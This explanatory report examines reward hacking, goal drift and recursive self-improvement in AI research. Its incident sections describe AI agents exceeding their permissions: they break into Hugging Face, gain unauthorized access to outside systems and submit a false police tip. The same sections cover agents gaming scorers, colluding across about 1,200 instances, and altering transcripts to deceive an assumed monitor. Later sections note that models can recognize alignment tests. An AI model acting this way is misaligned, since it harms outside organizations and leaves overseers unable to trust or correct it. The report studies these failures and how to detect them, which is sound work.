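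Gaming has longer-lasting effects when the score also trains the model. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5's weights on a reward of σ(1 + *s* − 1.8) for each correct kernel, where *s* is its speed-up and σ is a function that levels off at 1. A kernel that only matches the standard version gets a reward of 0.55, one twice as fast gets 0.77, and a fake tenfold speed-up gets almost exactly 1. Faking a hundredfold speed-up therefore adds almost nothing over faking a tenfold one, but an undetected fake still gets a higher reward than most genuine kernels. To detect hacks during training, Tehrani and colleagues used automatic code analysis and a language-model judge.

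### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident involved agents that were not modifying themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. After six days of work at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

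The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited that way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal repository, and one found that it could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

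Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform, and developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain such substitutions, and all those that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

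OpenAI had some warning from an earlier failure. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the repository, and on July 4 their heavy traffic caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on July 6, which erased the agents' messages, and let experiments restart on July 7. By the next evening, agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face grew quickly on July 11 and weakened the next day, when many of the agents' runs stopped at once. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's later repairs.

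### What METR found about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. They examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The categories in the table overlap.

| Reason that appeared in an agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
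| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records. But GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the agents into these groups, and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were running on the same model, and nearly all the others were running on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The sample also covers only agents that joined at the peak of the attack, so it leaves out those that started it.

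The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the behaviour. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part, and one blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Searches of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

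These findings are consistent with agents reward hacking to get a passing score and cooperating to do so. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, which maximizing their own scores would not explain. An OpenAI researcher said earlier training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

### Claude models on the open internet

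After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's initial finding of three incidents in security evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth and reports that in each one, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. The model's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. One outside partner had built all the evaluations.

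Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a related case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access while testing Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, but in some runs its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

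Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Engineers found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

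In the fourth kind of case, a model submitted a sensitive form. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it reached a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". Nothing in the published account suggests that the tip raised a score, so a gap in the instructions explains the submission better than reward hacking.

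*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic built to detect unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such actions.

### Denominators and missing cases

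The rate of these incidents depends heavily on the denominator. The table counts runs or agents that attacked or otherwise affected outside systems.

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents launched on ExploitGym (tens of thousands) | About 700 | At most 3.5% |
| OpenAI agents on the message board during the attack (533) | Over 480 | Over 90% |
| AISI's runs of Claude Mythos 5 (43) | 9 | 21% |
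| Runs in Anthropic's first search (141,006) | 6 | 0.004% |

The two shares for OpenAI describe the same attack. Few agents found the message board, but nearly all of those active on it during the attack joined in. AISI's rate is about 5,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates have different denominators, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more likely Mythos 5 is to misbehave than other Claude models. AISI gave every run internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes any run that might have obtained it. The right denominator for Anthropic would be the number of runs that had a connection and a reason to use it. No rate can be calculated for the October cases because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed.

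Published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers who evolve programs usually fix such failures and move on, and Lehman and colleagues had to ask their field for stories that had mostly circulated by word of mouth. The public is much more likely to hear about an attack on another company than about an agent that deletes a failing test. Reports also cluster because one disclosure prompts other organizations to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August.

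Undetected cases have the opposite effect. Anthropic's first search missed that incident because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which an automatic filter reduced to 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search with a 70 per cent chance of catching each incident would find all four about a quarter of the time. Detection would be even harder if agents altered their own transcripts, as some did at OpenAI.

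### Faulty tests or a general tendency

Good evidence supports treating many of these cases as ordinary bugs in tests. Ofria's programs evolved to behave differently during his tests without any awareness of being tested. Deleting an answer file earns full marks only if someone wrote an evaluator that allows it, and one set of repairs stopped every known exploit that Zhong and colleagues tried on KernelBench. The gap between o3's rates on RE-Bench and HCAST and the high share of impossible tasks in ExploitGym also suggest that test design matters a great deal.

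But bugs alone can't account for what the recent agents did. When METR asked o3 whether a hack it had just used matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no in all ten trials, so it could recognize the hack as unwanted. At OpenAI, replacing the repository removed one channel, and agents found another within two days. They spent most of their effort deceiving a transcript reader that they only assumed was there. A flaw in the scorer could not have caused that effort, although an impossible task may have prompted it.

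Some current models probably tend to look for a way around a test when the intended route fails and a high score still seems possible. This does not show that they have a lasting goal of cheating. The same models do much of their work honestly, and Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in only 1.3 per cent of runs on long engineering tasks. To measure the tendency, researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes on possible and impossible versions of the same task, using an evaluator with no known flaw.

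A self-improvement loop keeps a high-scoring exploit however it arose, so a model's tendency to hack mainly determines how soon the first exploit appears. If each proposal independently had a 0.7 per cent chance of containing a hack, the rate o3 showed on HCAST, a loop would have about an even chance of producing at least one hack in 100 proposals. At the RE-Bench rate, it would have about the same chance after two proposals.

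## What laboratory observations and expert arguments say about recursive self-improvement

The largest self-improvement loops run inside AI companies, where models write code, run experiments and help build their successors. Outsiders cannot rerun these loops or read most of their logs, so they rely on the figures that companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts disagreed about where such loops lead. Some expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, while others expected a plateau below human performance in at least some key areas.

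Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute, because both groups can explain contrary evidence. If models are bad at using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects them to the computer. If models automate more tasks each year, someone who expects slow progress can say that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Predictions about target drift have the same weakness unless forecasters specify an observation that would count against them.

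### Four predictions and their tests

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable goal-seeking system will protect its goal when it modifies itself, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents is a precise version of this argument. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as when storing the goal uses much of the system's resources.

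Experimenters could test the prediction by offering an agent an edit that raises its score but replaces its assigned goal. A goal-protecting agent would decline the edit or undo it later, and more capable models would do so more often. The experiments on self-rewriting coding agents, from STOP to AIDE², did not set up this conflict between score and goal. Even a clear positive result would not show that the protected goal was the right one, because a system's goal could drift while the system was too weak to protect it, and the system could later defend the changed goal.

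A second group expects selection on proxies to move systems away from the intended aim, whatever goals the systems hold. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness, judged from outside the loop, fell. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company-wide version, in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. If selection is the cause, changing the proxy halfway through a run should change the agents' behaviour within some number of rounds, whereas Omohundro's argument implies that capable agents would resist the change.

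Others expect self-improvement loops to stall. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but the results are too small to drive further gains. In another of their models, the parts of research that AI cannot do limit the pace of the whole. If coding took up 40 per cent of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would still take 60 per cent of the original time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, by contrast, that fully automated research could accelerate itself.

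Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that the key question is whether the feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing power. For example, if one round of automation raises a capability score by 10 points and each later round gains 0.8 times as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 points. If the ratio is 1.1 instead, every gain is larger than the last. The ignition test was a first step towards measuring this ratio, but it gave no clear result.

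A stall in self-improvement would limit how powerful a drifted system could become, but it would not prevent drift. In the search that produced the Lion optimizer, the proxy score kept rising after performance on the larger task had begun to fall. Even if real gains stall, therefore, the system will keep to its original aim only if people stop the loop at that point, which requires a measure other than the proxy.

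The most optimistic prediction is that hidden tests and human steering will keep loops on target. If so, a loop with a hidden grade, or with human checks at fixed points, should drift less than an otherwise identical loop without them. AIDE²'s loop had a hidden grade, but there was no matching loop without one for comparison. Hidden tests also work only while models cannot recognize them. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), a research note written for METR by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test can pass it and still behave differently elsewhere.

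### What the companies report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stated that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remained involved even as AI automated some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

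A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because the article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, a much looser standard than Pu and colleagues set. Such help could matter a great deal to a team without measurably shortening the whole process. The lab's work may also have changed between the two statements.

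OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but the company's computing capacity had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

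By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of newly merged code at Anthropic, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A more informative Anthropic study tested research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the earlier work and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model in April 2026 to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If those rates held generally, researchers would have to take unhelpful detours in over two thirds of all decisions for the model to make the better choice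 more than half the time. The judge may also share preferences with the models it was grading.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 14 per cent a year after it.

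AI's help with research is one possible cause of the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary one, that people did the research at a normal pace and its results arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim that this explanation is certainly true, but treats it as the default unless another proves better.

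Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several output tokens (pieces of text). A test of next-token prediction would not capture that skill.

Capability scores had already begun to rise faster, and this too may have little to do with self-improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup in late 2025. Both speedups may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

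Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four metrics showed no acceleration. That metric comes from a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the acceleration was partly confined to what companies were training for. Either selection on a proxy or a deliberate decision to specialize would produce this pattern.

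### Why none of these figures measures drift

These figures all describe speed, shares of labour or skill at prediction. To measure drift, researchers need a separate measure of the intended aim, repeated over the same rounds of improvement.

| Published figure | What could happen without changing it |
|---|---|
| People steer or contribute to 88% of code changes | They approve a change that removes an untested safeguard |
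| Over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks needed intervention | Researchers correct visible bugs and miss a gamed test |
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | The code increasingly serves the tests and not the users |
| Pretraining loss falls seven times faster | Later training gives two equally good predictors different habits |

A falling rate of intervention would also be ambiguous, because agents may have become better at the work or researchers may be checking it less closely.

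Pretraining loss is an especially poor measure of target drift. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless. A reward that favoured gaming during that stage would leave the original model's loss unchanged. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) illustrates how much this stage can change a model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. Companies could then meet the limit without slowing down.

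A company could measure drift more directly by giving each new model the same set of ordinary research tasks, some with a tempting way to game the result, and having people who did not build the tests judge the work. The results would be most informative if the company published them beside its figures on speed.

### From small loops to large ones

Self-improvement loops at companies differ from the published experiments in at least four ways that bear on drift. The first is that companies retrain the model's weights, while most scaffold experiments leave them frozen. Retraining probably makes drift more likely and certainly makes it harder to find. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and Shao and colleagues found the same effect in models that trained on their own tasks. But a company that pretrains a new model from scratch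 does not pass on the old weights, so drift would have to reach the new model through code, training data or tests that the old one produced. Anthropic considers it possible that sufficiently capable and aligned models would find better solutions to alignment than people have.

Most small experiments keep the evaluator fixed, but companies keep changing theirs. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and carry out safety training. An employee of one company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. The current generation of models therefore helps define success for the next, and higher scores may reflect a changed criterion. Pu and colleagues argue that revising the method of improvement can also invalidate earlier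 safety checks. Changing evaluators does let people repair faulty ones between rounds. On balance, it probably increases drift unless companies keep the older evaluators and regularly rescore new models with them.

Errors can accumulate over long runs. Li and colleagues consider a run in which each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, provided all earlier steps were. The probability that *L* steps are all correct is then at least *p*^*L*. With *p* at 0.95, this lower bound is about one half after 13 steps and 0.6 per cent after 100. If someone checks the work every 13 steps and corrects any error with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance that any check leaves an error in place over 100 steps is below 4 per cent.

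That result depends heavily on the quality of the checks. If each check corrected an error only 90 per cent of the time, the same formula would allow a risk of 33 per cent. Years of work are therefore most dangerous if checking gets worse as output grows. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and the company now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. A long run gives people more time to notice a problem. But Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in advance, for every program in a broad class, whether it will keep its goal forever, so someone has to keep checking while the loop runs.

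The time it takes to test full-size models reduces some forms of drift and increases others. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a company can compare only a few full-size candidates. It is therefore less likely than a search over thousands of programs to select a candidate that scored well through luck or a rare exploit. But the company must also choose between ideas by testing them on small models, where an idea can succeed for reasons that disappear at full size.

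Anthropic encountered this problem when its agents researched whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so this failure could have occurred without any change in the agents' goals.

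Toner and colleagues find that evaluations contain far too few "messy" tasks, those with vague instructions or results that are hard to measure, because clear, measurable ones are easier to specify and grade. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that popular benchmarks are not truly held out, since companies treat them as training goals. Both problems make drift on unmeasured work more likely, even if each score has little noise.

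### Whether scaffold experiments count

Some critics would reject the comparison altogether. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) points out that an agent that writes software, finds an error and repairs it may make the workflow more autonomous without changing the intelligence behind it. On this view, recursive self-improvement requires the system to become better at producing improvements. Some observers whom Toner and colleagues describe go further and compare AI research tools to spreadsheets or modern programming languages.

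The objection is right about much of the evidence, since rewriting a file editor does not make a language model more intelligent. It is weaker against the hyperagents, whose transferred meta agents scored a median of 0.62 on imp@50 although the models' weights never changed. If scaffold experiments are too unlike real recursive self-improvement to show that it will accelerate, their failure to accelerate is equally poor evidence that it will stall.

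Small experiments are better evidence about drift in more capable systems than about the speed of self-improvement, at least when the drift comes from selection. An archive that keeps an unsafe program because of an old score would also keep it with a more intelligent editor, unless someone updated the score. The rates of drift in small experiments do not carry over, because a smarter editor might write fewer faulty programs or find exploits that a weaker one would miss.

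### Improving people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should train models to do research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, rather than build systems that do research without them. They consider autonomous self-improvement dangerous and possibly slow to arrive. They expect collaboration to bring faster progress, because people and models have different strengths, and safer progress, because people stay involved in setting the direction.

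Anthropic's study of research decisions gives the first claim some support. Its models often improved on a researcher's poor choices but seldom on good ones, so a team that knew when to defer to the model could do better than either alone. But Anthropic used hindsight to sort the choices into good and poor, which a team could not do while making them.

The claim that joint work between people and AI keeps a self-improvement loop on target depends on more than having a person present. Toner and colleagues expect that greater automation would leave fewer results that people can understand and less time to review them, and that competition would push companies to automate as fast as they can. A developer could test the claim by running two versions of the same loop, one in which people only approve finished changes and another in which they also choose the problems and inspect the tests. If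 the claim is right, the second version should drift less for the same gain in capability.

Human decisions can also have less effect on a company's self-improvement loop than they appear to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed.
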